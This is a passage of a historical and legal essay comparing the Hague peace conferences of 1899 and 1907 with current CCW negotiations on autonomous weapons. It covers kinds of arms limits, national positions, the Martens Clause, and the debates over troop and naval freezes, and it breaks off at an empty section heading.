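# The Hague Conferences of 1899 and 1907 as a Model for Agreements on Autonomous Weapons

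## The two Hague conferences and the weapons now under negotiation

At the Hague peace conferences of 1899 and 1907, governments negotiated over armaments, the conduct of war and the peaceful settlement of disputes. Russia called the 1899 conference largely to stop the growth of armies, navies and military budgets. Delegates did not agree on any such limits at either conference, but they did agree to binding rules about how armies may fight and to ban the use of a few particular weapons. International courts still apply some of those rules.

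Governments now face a comparable choice over autonomous weapons, which select targets and apply force to them without further human intervention once a person has activated them. The most widely supported proposal would ban some of these weapons and restrict how armies use the rest, but would not cap how many a state may own. The Hague conferences are the best-known case of states settling for roughly this kind of rule after failing to limit arsenals, so their record is an obvious one to compare with the proposal.

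### Why Russia called a conference

On 24 August 1898 the Russian foreign minister, Count Muraviev, surprised the diplomats at his weekly reception in St Petersburg with a circular note proposing, on behalf of Tsar Nicholas II, an international conference on peace and on limiting armaments. James Brown Scott's *The Hague Conventions and Declarations of 1899 and 1907* (1915) reprints the note in full, and much of it is about money. Muraviev complained that governments were spending hundreds of millions on weapons that would "lose all value" with the next discovery, so they could never stop buying. He called the armed peace "a crushing burden". He also thought that the more each power armed, the less security it got, and that the race, if it went on, would bring about the very catastrophe that governments were arming to avert.

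Few people in the foreign ministries took this at face value. The historian Geoffrey Best's 1999 lecture, *Peace conferences and the century of total war*, gives two reasons why Russia might want a halt. It was trying to modernise its industry and communications, and felt the cost of arms more painfully than Germany and Austria-Hungary did. Austria-Hungary was also fitting out its army with new artillery, which Russia would have preferred not to match. The Tsar had probably also come across the work of Ivan Bloch, a railway magnate whose book, published the same year as the circular, argued that new technology had made war pointless. Best guesses that the motives were mixed. The legal scholar Betsy Baker (2009), in *Hague Peace Conferences (1899 and 1907)*, adds that Russia was arming heavily at the time, which is why some see the call as an attempt to drop out of a race with Britain and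 Germany. None of this contradicts the circular, which is open about cost, but other governments noticed that a freeze would suit a state struggling to keep up.

In January 1899 Muraviev conceded in a second circular that several powers had begun "fresh armaments" since August, and he listed eight subjects for discussion.

### Three kinds of limit

Muraviev's eight subjects included quite different kinds of measures. The first was a freeze, under which no power would increase its land and sea forces or its war budget for an agreed term, and governments would study how to reduce them later. This is a holdings limit, a rule on what a state may possess, build or spend. The fourth item included another, a pledge to build no more warships with rams.

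Other proposals would have banned the use of a particular weapon. Muraviev wanted to prohibit the discharge of projectiles or explosives from balloons, and the use of submarine torpedo boats in naval battles. Under such a ban, a state may keep the weapon as long as it does not use it in war. The second item, also a ban on use, would have forbidden armies and fleets to employ any new firearm, new explosive or stronger powder. In practice it would have worked much like a limit on holdings, because an army that cannot employ a new rifle has little reason to buy one.

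Muraviev also proposed general rules of conduct, which apply whatever weapon a soldier uses. He proposed extending the Geneva Convention of 1864, which protects wounded soldiers, to naval war and giving neutral status to boats that rescue the shipwrecked. He also wanted to revise a code of land warfare that a conference in Brussels had drafted in 1874 but governments had never ratified. The eighth item, on mediation and voluntary arbitration, concerned avoiding war and did not limit any weapon.

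Rules on use govern what a state may do with its weapons in war, and they include both bans on using a particular weapon and general rules of conduct. The Hague pattern is to agree on binding rules on use while leaving the size of arsenals unlimited. A state can exceed a cap on troops or budgets in peacetime, but it can break a rule on use only once it is fighting.

### Who came

Muraviev did not want the conference in the capital of a Great Power, where he thought political interests would interfere, and the Dutch government agreed to host it. Delegations from 26 states met on 18 May 1899 and finished at the end of July. Twenty were European. China, Japan, Persia and Siam came from Asia, and the United States and Mexico from the Americas. Russia started from the list of states with diplomats in St Petersburg, and political objections then shortened it. Britain, as Best recounts, would not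 let the Boer republics of Transvaal and the Orange Free State appear as sovereign states, and Italy objected to the Vatican. Russia invited no African state. Colonies had no delegations, although the powers that ruled them treated the agreements as covering colonial territory. Each state had one vote, however many delegates it sent.

The second conference took longer to arrange. John Hay, the US Secretary of State, proposed it in October 1904 while Russia and Japan were at war, and Russia replied that it could not take part for the time being. After the peace, President Roosevelt let the Tsar issue the formal invitation. The conference sat from 15 June to 18 October 1907 with 43 delegations by Baker's count, 19 of them from Latin America. Africa was again absent. The programme Russia proposed in 1906, which Scott also reprints, expressly left out any question about "the limitation of military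 or naval forces", the subject that had prompted the 1899 conference.

### What the delegates agreed, and with what force

The results took several legal forms. A convention was an ordinary treaty, binding on a government once that government had signed and ratified it. A declaration was a short, equally binding treaty that banned one method of war. The Final Act of the International Peace Conference of 1899 provides that each convention and declaration is a separate act, so a government could accept the ban on gas and refuse the ban on expanding bullets.

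Resolutions and voeux (French for "wishes") were not binding. They expressed the opinion of the conference as a body, and governments did not sign them individually. Scott, whom Baker quotes, explains that delegates kept silent and let the conference adopt a resolution on the understanding that it did not control what their governments did. The Final Act was also a non-binding summary, which gave some delegates who lacked the authority to commit their governments something to sign. The 1907 Final Act also uses the word "declaration" for a statement in favour of compulsory arbitration, but unlike the weapons declarations, that statement had no binding force.

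| Result | Year | Form | What it did | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulations on land war | 1899, revised 1907 | Annex to a convention | Set rules on prisoners, bombardment, spies, truces and occupation | General rules of conduct |
| Balloons | 1899, renewed 1907 | Declaration | Banned launching projectiles and explosives from balloons or by similar new methods | Ban on using one weapon |
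| Gas | 1899 | Declaration | Banned projectiles whose only object is to spread asphyxiating or harmful gases | Ban on using one weapon |
| Expanding bullets | 1899 | Declaration | Banned bullets that expand or flatten easily in the body | Ban on using one weapon |
| Permanent Court of Arbitration | 1899, revised 1907 | Convention | Gave states a standing panel of arbitrators for their disputes | None: settles disputes |
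| Naval conventions | 1907 | Eight of the thirteen conventions | Covered contact mines, naval bombardment, merchant ships, neutral rights and a prize court | Mostly general rules of conduct |
| Armaments and war budgets | 1899, repeated in part 1907 | Resolutions and a voeu | Called limits desirable and asked governments to study them | Holdings limit, as a wish only |

In 1899 a commission considered proposals to limit holdings of arms, but its members could not agree on a convention. The conference instead adopted a resolution that a restriction of military spending was "extremely desirable", and a voeu, or wish, that governments "may examine the possibility of an agreement" on forces and budgets. Baker points out that this is feeble even as a wish, because the delegates asked a later conference to take up neutral rights and naval bombardment but asked governments only to look into armaments.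 The Second Peace Conference (1907) confirmed the resolution, observed that military expenditure had "considerably increased in almost every country", and recommended that governments resume studying the matter.

The rules on use fared much better, at least on paper. By 1901 every signatory of the three 1899 conventions except China and Turkey had ratified them. Under the Regulations on land war, a warring state's choice of ways to harm its enemy "is not unlimited". Baker, following the legal scholar Detlev Vagts, treats this sentence as perhaps the conferences' most lasting legacy on armaments. After the Second World War the Nuremberg tribunal held that the 1907 version of the Regulations had become customary law, which binds states whether or not they signed. Best concludes that nothing came of disarmament in 1899, while arbitration and the laws of war got "a running start".

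A binding rule does not ensure that armies obey it. Belligerents in the First World War used gas on a large scale despite the declaration of 1899. Some of the 1907 texts, including the one to create a prize court, never took effect, and the third conference that the delegates recommended never met.

The preamble to the 1899 convention on land war also contains what lawyers now call the Martens Clause. In cases the Regulations do not cover, it keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of principles drawn from established usage and from "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience", as quoted in *The Martens Clause and the Laws of Armed Conflict* (2010). Fyodor Martens, a jurist in the Russian delegation, drafted it to get past a diplomatic deadlock, according to the Lieber Institute's *Study 2.0 Featuring the Martens Clause*. *The origins, causes and enduring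 significance of the Martens Clause* (2022) describes it as a spontaneous compromise that Martens proposed in the middle of the negotiations. The clause is used to block the argument that whatever a treaty fails to mention must be lawful, which is why people invoke it whenever a new weapon appears.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a UN framework treaty with 128 states parties and five attached protocols on specific weapons (Magnus Løvold, *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, 2026). Its members began talks on autonomous weapons in the 2010s, first in informal meetings of experts and then in a formal Group of Governmental Experts that a 2016 review conference set up (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*). They decide by consensus, and in November 2026 they gave the group two more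 years to produce an instrument but left open whether it would be binding (JURIST, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026).

*A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons as those that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". Suppose a crew launches a small aircraft with an explosive charge toward a valley some kilometres away. The aircraft circles, compares its camera images with a stored description of a tank, and dives on the first match. The crew chose the valley, the hour and the type of target, but nobody chose that tank or saw it before the strike. A drone that a pilot steers by video into the same tank does the same damage, but it is not an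 autonomous weapon because the pilot picked the target.

The longer definition in the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) covers a combination of weapons and technological components "that can identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a person has set the parameters of the target, so the definition includes the tank-hunting aircraft even though its crew supplied the target description. A weapon also counts if it can be used merely to injure or to damage objects.

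All three verbs have to apply. That probably excludes the contact mine, the simplest device that strikes without a human decision, because it explodes against any ship that touches it and does not identify its target. The delegates of 1907 wrote a convention on contact mines at sea. The ICRC's shorter wording would arguably include such mines.

On 4 September 2026, just before the group adopted its final report, the chair stated some further understandings of the definition, which are recorded in a United Nations transcript. Whether a system meets the definition depends on what it is capable of doing. The group had considered but not adopted wordings based on a weapon's purpose or primary function, so a gun with an automatic mode would seem to count even if its crew normally aims it by hand. The chair also said that a system may fall outside the definition if personnel have themselves determined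 a specific group of targets, such as a particular enemy formation. Giving the system a category of target and letting it determine which objects to strike does not exclude it. A missile that an officer sends at an identified column of tanks is therefore a different case from an aircraft sent out to look for tanks.

The value of this agreement is open to doubt. *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a post on the European international-law blog EJIL: Talk!, is subtitled "Consensus Without Agreement?". Shortly before the adoption, Turkey said it would join the consensus on the understanding that the text creates no new legal obligations and that the definition is only descriptive. In Hague terms, the September report is much closer to a voeu, a non-binding wish, than to a declaration.

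### The duties that already apply

International humanitarian law governs conduct in war, and the Hague Regulations are among its older written parts. Three of its duties come up constantly in the Geneva talks. Distinction requires attackers to direct their attacks at combatants and military objectives, never at civilians or civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. Precautions require attackers to take feasible steps to check what the target is, choose weapons and timing that spare civilians, and call off the attack if the facts turn out to be different.

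Each of these requires a judgement about a particular attack, which autonomy makes harder. The commander who launches the tank-hunting aircraft has to make that judgement before anyone knows what it will find, or exactly where and when. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers before returning to ordinary service. The bus may be a lawful target when the commander launches the weapon and a protected object when the weapon arrives. Tanks, military radars and warships cause less difficulty because they are military whatever they are doing, though a tank's crew may be trying to surrender.

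The *Rolling text* treats humanitarian law as applying in full to autonomous weapons, and Russia, which opposes a new treaty, argues that existing law already governs them. The dispute is over whether that law is enough. The *Rolling text* also borrows directly from the Hague conferences. It repeats that the right to choose methods or means of warfare "is not unlimited", and it includes a version of the Martens Clause, with the phrase "dictates of public conscience".

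One provision of the draft goes further than the Hague declarations by restricting possession. States are to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, apart from a minimum quantity for training and countermeasures. The rule is narrow because it covers only weapons that no army could lawfully use anyway, and it does not limit how many other autonomous weapons a state could build.

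## Three views on copying the Hague pattern

In November 2026 governments put off deciding whether new rules on autonomous weapons will be binding, because they disagree about what such rules could achieve. Supporters of a treaty want binding rules on use now and would not limit the size of arsenals, which is essentially the Hague pattern. The United States and Russia argue that existing law already governs these weapons. Other critics, including a historian of naval mines and a scholar of military law, doubt that a rule on use can survive a war, which is the main argument for limiting the weapons themselves. The positions overlap more than the speeches in Geneva suggest, and several authors accept the premises of one position but reject its conclusion.

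### Binding rules on use, without limits on arsenals

Humanitarian law binds anyone who launches an autonomous weapon, but it does not spell out what that person has to do, and governments disagree about it. Supporters of a treaty want to settle the matter in a binding text. They argue that most states are ready to do so, that the text would attach a stigma to breaches, and that all of this is easier before the weapons spread. They conclude that states should soon adopt a two-tier treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the use of the rest, without waiting to agree on numbers.

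The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) covers this gap most fully. The ICRC argues that because a commander has to judge an attack before knowing what the weapon will strike, that judgement must cover every strike the weapon could make, over the whole area and for as long as the weapon stays active. A commander can do this only if tight limits keep the possible outcomes few. The ICRC believes that existing law already implies many of these limits and that a rigorous national review of a new weapon should identify them. It still wants a treaty, partly because governments interpret the existing law differently and partly because it thinks that law leaves some humanitarian and ethical questions open.

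Laura Bruun, a researcher at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), illustrates the gap with one duty. Nobody disputes that attackers must take feasible precautions to spare civilians, but states have not settled what is feasible for the user of an autonomous weapon, or what this implies about where the weapon may operate and what it may attack. Earlier treaties answered such questions with restrictions. The amended mines protocol of 1996, for example, set out specific duties to mark, fence and clear minefields.

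Supporters also have the backing of many governments. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) reports that 130 countries favour a binding instrument and more than 70 are ready to negotiate from the expert group's draft. Before the November conference, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The ICRC calls regulation "essential and within reach" and argues that weapons makers would also benefit, because they would know the limits before paying for redesigns.

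Bruun is more cautious about what states will accept. In past negotiations, a weapon's military usefulness shaped the result more than anything else, and the CCW's outright bans mostly cover weapons that no army wanted. The two-tier design partly addresses this problem by asking armies to give up only some weapons and uses. The ICRC notes that bans on anti-personnel mines and blinding lasers did not stop states from developing anti-vehicle mines or lasers aimed at equipment.

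The claim about stigma rests on the record of later treaties. *Regulating new tools of warfare*, from the Canadian peace research organisation Project Ploughshares, gives landmines and cluster munitions as examples of weapons that militaries once thought indispensable and that most states now reject. It also traces six modern treaties back to weaker predecessors. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons, and decades later states banned the weapons altogether. A supporter can therefore accept a modest rule on use as a first step. On timing, the ICRC points to the protocol on blinding lasers, which states adopted before any army had fielded the weapon, so nobody had to give anything up to comply.

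One of the supporters' demands goes beyond the Hague pattern. The ICRC and Stop Killer Robots both want a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, and the ICRC's proposed wording of August 2026 would forbid states to develop such weapons as well as use them. A ban on development applies in peacetime, which makes it a holdings limit. The draft before the expert group that month contained no such ban. In its *Statement to CCW GGE consultation on lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2026), Human Rights Watch also complained that the draft's prohibitions largely repeated existing law. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement to the group that September, Bonnie Docherty nevertheless urged states to adopt the text "in either its current form or a stronger one".

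The ICRC's position paper cites the 1907 convention on contact mines as an early set of limits on a weapon that fires without a human decision, and the 1899 declaration on expanding bullets as one of several rules that protect people more strictly than objects. It takes from them the technique of regulating one weapon at a time. Bruun makes a similar argument from treaties of the 1970s onward, and Stop Killer Robots makes its case without citing the Hague conferences.

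### Existing law is enough

The United States and Russia both conclude, from overlapping premises, that a treaty would add little. Humanitarian law applies to every weapon, including those invented after it was written. Its duties fall on people, so a commander who deploys a machine is responsible for what it does. How closely a person has to supervise depends on the weapon and the setting, so any single treaty standard would be wrong for some cases. Autonomy may also make attacks more accurate, in which case a premature restriction could leave civilians worse off. If these premises are right, national policy, legal review of new weapons and voluntary commitments are enough.

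In the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), Gerald Mako and Aasim Al-Thani set out the American version. It rests on a Pentagon directive, issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, that requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. American officials insist that the appropriate level is not fixed. Mako and Al-Thani write, for example, that a system shooting down drones under heavy attack may need less human input than a loitering munition (a drone that circles while it looks for a target) over a city. At the March 2026 session, the US delegation rejected the phrase "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead. American delegates also argue that a fixed standard would handicap their forces against enemies who accept no such standard.

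Washington has not always ruled out a treaty. A State Department spokesperson quoted by Breaking Defense (2023) said that negotiating one amid "such fundamental divergences" was likely to fail. The spokesperson said states should first clarify how existing law restricts autonomous weapons, starting from a 2022 proposal by the United States, Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan and South Korea, and could responsibly develop a formal treaty only after that. In October 2025 the United States (2025) called the expert group the best forum and asked more states to endorse a set of Draft Articles, which eleven had done. At the November 2026 conference, JURIST reported, it favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions. American delegates had already shown interest in the benefits of autonomy in the United States' *Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)* (2020),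 where they called working out how the technology could serve humanitarian ends one of the principal challenges.

Russia agrees that people must answer for the use of force but holds that each state should decide the "forms and methods" of human control for itself, as Mako explains in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026). Russia accepts that a state may limit a weapon's targets, area and hours of operation, test it in realistic conditions, train its operators and build in a way to switch it off. Treaty supporters ask for nearly the same measures, but the two sides disagree over whether an international rule may require them.

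Russia also maintains that well-designed systems would be more precise than soldiers and would not suffer from fatigue or stress. Konstantin Vorontsov (2026), in *Выступление руководителя делегации Российской Федерации*, told the UN Disarmament Commission that military technology can improve compliance with humanitarian law, though he acknowledged that it can also create new risks. The previous autumn, Vorontsov (2025), in *Statement by Russia*, praised the expert group for striking "a reasonable balance" between humanitarian concerns and defence interests. According to Løvold, who supports a treaty, the Russian delegation refused to accept even the word "negotiate" in November 2026.

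Russia and the United States both rely on legal review to catch unlawful weapons early. Article 36 of the 1977 first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions obliges its parties to determine whether the use of a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Russia says it conducts these reviews under its national procedures, and the Pentagon conducts its own under its law-of-war programme. In principle, a reviewer who cannot predict what a weapon will do should stop it before any unit receives it.

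Mako and Al-Thani give the American model only conditional support. They grant that it may offer flexibility "that international rules would struggle to match", but think it needs minimum review protocols, more explainable systems and graded control requirements for high-risk functions if it is to last. Mako is harsher on Russia, and argues that its drone attacks on civilians in Ukraine contradict its claim that such technology improves compliance.

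Several states do not fit either camp. India (2025) voted in committee for the text that became the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), a resolution that passed by 164 votes to 6. But India wants the subject to stay in the CCW and seeks a balance there between military necessity and humanitarian concerns. China, Israel, Russia and the United States declined to sign a voluntary joint declaration at a 2026 summit on responsible military AI in Spain, according to CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*. A SIPRI researcher argues in Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* that the choice between a treaty and no treaty is "more apparent than real", because policymakers are weighing a range of options.

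In these statements, neither the United States nor Russia presents the Hague conferences as a model. Russia does rely on the Martens Clause, a product of the conferences, as one of the existing rules that it says make a treaty unnecessary.

### Limits on the weapons themselves

Richard Dunley, a historian of the British navy's use of mines, uses the Hague conferences as a precedent throughout *Mines*. He regards the contact mine as the original autonomous weapon, although the expert group's definition probably excludes it. Before 1914, almost all British opinion held that mines were illegal and unethical, because they struck without a human decision and endangered neutral ships. The 1907 conference agreed only to weak limits on them. Within months of the outbreak of war, the British government was ordering mines on a huge scale, although the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, had called them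 "a hellish device".

Dunley's explanation is that mines were cheap and effective, and that each navy prepared to lay them because it expected its enemies to do so. Weapons that act by themselves also make it easier for a state to deny responsibility, which weakens the trust that arms control depends on. He expects modern autonomous weapons to share all these features, so he thinks moral agreement will not be enough. The disadvantages of deploying the weapons must outweigh the advantages, and states need enough transparency to be confident that their rivals are complying.

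In an essay for the Hoover Institution, Lena Trabucco of the Centre for Military Studies in Copenhagen draws a similar warning from the 1899 ban on expanding bullets. Weak enforcement undermined the ban, as did the argument of many colonial powers that it covered only wars among European nations. She contrasts it with the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which extended the 1925 ban on use to production, possession and transfer. An international organisation inspects for compliance with the convention, and Trabucco credits this monitoring and near-universal condemnation with turning a formal treaty into a taboo.

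These warnings support an argument for limiting holdings of the weapons as well as their use. A rule on use applies in war, when an army has the most reason to break it and outsiders have the most trouble telling whether it has. An army that already owns thousands of the weapons can break the rule overnight. A limit on making or owning them applies in peacetime and gives inspectors something to look for, and a state that later decides to cheat must first build the weapons.

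Neither author goes that far. Dunley asks for transparency and does not propose a ban on possession. Trabucco thinks AI weapons are "too diffuse to ban outright". States have no common definition of them, civilian algorithms can serve military purposes, the major powers fear falling behind, and software leaves few physical traces to inspect. She wants governments to adapt the law before a catastrophe forces them to, or at least find a middle ground through policy.

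Ildar Begishev, a legal scholar at a university in Kazan, proposes a full ban. His *United Nations Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Use* (2026) drafts a binding preventive treaty that would outlaw making autonomous weapons as well as using them. The proposal is surprising from a scholar in Russia, whose government opposes much weaker rules.

A limit on holdings can also stop short of a ban. Project Ploughshares distinguishes structural restrictions, which cover a weapon's development, deployment or quantity, from operational limits on its targets and missions. Older treaties contain several kinds of structural restriction, and each would apply differently to the tank-hunting aircraft described earlier.

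| Kind of limit | Treaty that uses it | Effect on a tank-hunting autonomous aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction on use | Amended mines protocol, 1996 | An army may own any number but may launch them only under agreed conditions |
| Ban on possession | Chemical Weapons Convention, 1993 | No army may build or keep one |
| Cap on numbers | US and Soviet or Russian treaties on nuclear arsenals, such as SALT II | An army may keep only an agreed number |
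| Minimum size | St Petersburg Declaration, 1868 | An army may keep the aircraft if it exceeds a set weight or payload |

The minimum size is probably the least familiar of these. In 1868 the St Petersburg Declaration banned explosive projectiles weighing less than 400 grams, which outlawed exploding bullets but not artillery shells. The 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions similarly exempts certain weapons that hold fewer than ten submunitions if, among other conditions, each submunition weighs more than four kilograms. A weight threshold for drones would ban the small, cheap machines best suited to hunting individual people or attacking in very large numbers, but let armies keep heavier ones for use against vehicles. A cap on numbers would be closest to the freeze that Muraviev proposed in 1898.

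States can also abandon limits on the weapons they hold when they feel threatened. Benjamin Duerr, a political scientist and legal scholar, invokes the Hague conferences too, but for arms control in general rather than autonomous weapons. He notes that Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Poland and Finland announced they would leave the treaty banning possession of anti-personnel mines because their armies needed freedom to choose their weapons. He thinks international organisations and procedures for dealing with violations have eased such fears since 1899 but not removed them.

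### The Martens Clause and machines that select people

Some objections to autonomous weapons do not depend on whether the weapons would obey the law. The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons* reports that in August 2026 UN Secretary-General António Guterres and the ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, warned in a joint statement that the world was close to crossing "a moral red line" by letting machines target humans. JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026) quotes an ICRC expert as saying that such weapons reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations".

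The Martens Clause is the obvious legal basis for this objection. If letting a machine choose a person to kill offends the principles of humanity and the public conscience, it may already be unlawful, even though no treaty mentions it. *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems in the Context of Multinational Disarmament*, from the Russian think tank PIR Center, uses "rather radical" to describe the opinion that these weapons raise fundamental ethical issues even if they could fully comply with the law.

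Much depends on how strongly one reads the Martens Clause. On a modest reading, it means only that a weapon is not lawful just because no treaty bans it. On a stronger reading, the standards of humanity and public conscience can make a weapon unlawful by themselves. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective way of dealing with rapid change in military technology, but did not declare any weapon illegal based on the clause alone.

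Russia's position on the clause is awkward. Mako reports that Russia counts it among the rules that govern autonomous weapons, so Russia accepts that it applies to them. But if the law had no gaps, as Russia also says, a clause written to cover gaps would add little. Russia presumably means that the clause applies but forbids nothing in this case, which is the point in dispute.

The clause also creates a problem for treaty supporters, because if it already outlawed machines that target people, they would hardly need a new prohibition. The ICRC avoids this problem by leaving the clause outside the scope of its legal position paper, although it warns that without clear limits future practice could undermine "the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience". It bases its proposed ban on ethics and, separately, on the risk of unlawful attacks, because a soldier may surrender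 or be wounded after a weapon is launched but before it strikes. The second ground is probably more useful in a negotiation, because a government that thinks the clause proves nothing can still accept that a machine might fail to recognise a surrender.

There is also no agreed way to find out what the public conscience dictates. Supporters can point to the 130 countries that want a binding instrument, and opponents can reply that two of the strongest military powers are not among them.

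### Five points on which the views part

The three positions give different answers to five questions, and the Hague record bears on each of them.

1. Why did the conferences fail to limit armaments? A treaty supporter can take the failure as a reason not to ask for such limits now. Washington and Moscow could draw the wider lesson that great powers reject outside limits on any weapon they expect to need. Those who favour holdings limits have to show that the obstacle was something states can now remove, such as the lack of any way to check on one another.
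2. Did the Hague weapons rules hold once war came? Supporters of a treaty need them to have restrained armies at least sometimes, or to have prepared the way for stronger rules. Dunley and Trabucco think they mostly failed, and a government that trusts existing law could cite the same failures against adding more of it.
3. Can anyone write a workable rule on autonomy? Bruun believes a prohibition can cover a function or a use without a precise definition of the weapon. American officials think any fixed standard of human control will be wrong for some weapons. A ban on possession or a cap needs the sharpest definition of all, since inspectors must know what to count.
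4. Can one state tell whether another is complying? Russia and the United States would leave legal reviews to each government. Dunley and Trabucco regard outside checking as a condition of success, whereas many treaty supporters expect a clear rule to do some good even where checking is weak.
5. Which states have to agree? Stop Killer Robots wants willing states to go ahead if others refuse. Russia insists on the consensus of the CCW, and the United States also prefers that forum. Limits on holdings need the main military powers most, because few states will give up a useful weapon while their rivals keep it.

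## Why the conferences could not agree to limit armaments

The record gives some support, but not much, to the explanation that the Hague conferences failed to limit armaments only because nobody could check whether states were keeping their word. That explanation would encourage those who favour limits on holdings, since modern inspection might make checking easier. Delegates did mention the difficulty of supervision when they discussed rifles and naval guns, but usually after several other objections, most of which would have stood even if every state had opened its arsenals to inspectors.

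Two early accounts, both based on the official minutes, describe the proposals and the votes. *The Two Hague Conferences and Their Contributions to International Law* (Hull, 1908) covers both meetings. William Hull was an American historian who reported on the second conference as a journalist. *The Limitation of Armaments* (Wehberg, 1921) lists how individual states voted. It is the English version of a survey that the German jurist Hans Wehberg wrote for the Interparliamentary Union, an association of members of parliaments. The two books' vote counts differ in a few places, but according to both, none of the proposals below became a rule.

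### The freeze on troops and army budgets

Auguste Beernaert, the Belgian politician who chaired the commission on armaments, left the Tsar's main subject until 23 June 1899, five weeks into the conference, because he preferred to start where agreement was likelier. *The Peace Conference at the Hague* (1900), by Holls, an American delegate, reports that Beernaert opened the debate by asking how states should have their troop numbers "fixed and verified", which raised verification before anyone had made a proposal.

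Colonel Gilinsky, the Russian military expert, then proposed that for five years no state would increase its military budget or the number of troops it kept at home in peacetime. The treaty would, if possible, give a troop figure for every power. Colonial troops would not count. Three days later Gilinsky asked the others to treat Russian forces in Central Asia and the Amur district as colonial too, because of their distance from the rest of Russia.

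The Russians wanted to freeze armaments, and Hawkins (1986) stresses in *Captain Mahan, Admiral Fisher and Arms Control at the Hague, 1899* that they did not mean to change existing levels or upset the balance of power. But a freeze preserves the existing balance, and not every government was content with the balance of 1899. Gilinsky offered as proof of good faith that Russia called up no more than 29.5% of its young men while some other states called up at least twice that share, which meant Russia was giving up more room to grow.

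Colonel Gross von Schwarzhoff, the German expert, first denied that there was a problem. The German people were "not crushed beneath the weight of expenditures and taxes", he told the commission, and they regarded military service as a patriotic duty. His main argument was that troop numbers are a poor measure of an army's strength, which also depends on how long conscripts serve, what duties reservists have, how many regiments there are, where the fortresses stand and how good the railways are. A state could therefore grow stronger without adding troops, and a rival that could not copy its methods would need to be free to respond in another way.

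The exemption for colonial troops made agreement harder. Schwarzhoff observed that some territories lay so close to the mother country that troops stationed there would certainly join a continental war. He was presumably referring to French North Africa. With the exemption, the limits would not have protected countries outside Europe, because the only armies that threatened them were the colonial forces that Gilinsky wanted to leave unlimited.

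Germany also had a more specific reason, which Wehberg quotes from the same speech. A law already in force provided for the German army to keep growing until 1902 or 1903, so Germany could not hold its numbers steady even for two years. Baron de Bildt, a delegate of Sweden and Norway, made a similar complaint from a much weaker position. He objected that the Russian plan treated armies that had already modernised the same as those still reorganising, and that it made no allowance for short-service armies that were plainly fit only for defence.

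Gilinsky replied that the delegates did not need an exact rule for everyone if they could find a formula that satisfied most of them, and that states could arrange to enforce it once they had agreed. The commission passed the question to a small committee of officers. All of them except Gilinsky concluded that fixing troop numbers would be very difficult without also regulating the other elements of national defence, and that regulating those elements by treaty would be no less difficult, because each country organised them on different principles. When Beernaert invited discussion of this report, nobody spoke, and he took the silence as approval.

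Bildt then warned the delegates that the public would say of their work, "It is not enough!" Léon Bourgeois, a former French prime minister, responded with the sentence that became the conference's resolution in favour of restricting military expenditure.

Inspections could not have met Schwarzhoff's objection. Anyone can count soldiers in barracks, at least roughly, but even an exact count would not have shown whether two armies were in balance. The committee kept no minutes, so the officers may have said more about trust in private. But neither their report nor the speeches that Hull and Wehberg reproduce give cheating as a reason for rejecting the troop freeze.

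### The freeze on naval budgets

Captain Scheine, the Russian naval expert, proposed a looser limit for fleets. Each government would set its own naval budget at any level, tell the others, and not exceed that total for three years. The total could be higher than current spending, and Scheine said Russia's would be about 10% higher. Each government would also publish in advance the total tonnage of warships it meant to build, the number of officers and men, and its spending on coastal fortifications, docks and arsenals.

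The proposed naval freeze was the least intrusive limit on holdings under discussion, and it included its own system of disclosure. Only the Dutch delegate spoke in favour. Delegates from eight countries objected, most commonly on constitutional grounds. Parliaments shared control of spending, some voted budgets every year, and a government could not promise what its parliament would do. Another objection was that each government would have to choose its figure without knowing the others'. Each would choose a high figure for fear of setting it too low, and the freeze might then lead to more ships than if there were no freeze.

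The naval subcommission split five to five, with five abstentions, on whether to send the question back to governments for study. It then voted seven to one, with seven abstentions, to ask governments for instructions so that the conference could still decide. On 30 June the full commission concluded that there was not enough time to get the instructions. The conference sat for another four weeks, so this conclusion was probably a polite way of ending the matter. Scheine resisted at first but gave in.

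Wehberg wrote in 1911 that several eminent jurists by then considered the constitutional reasons for rejecting the naval draft false. Three of the jurists he named, Zorn, Renault and Lammasch, had been delegates to the conference for Germany, France and Austria-Hungary respectively. A parliament can approve a treaty that restricts its later budgets. However, the weakness of the objection is not evidence that the governments would have agreed to the draft if someone had corrected them.

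### Rifles, guns and powder

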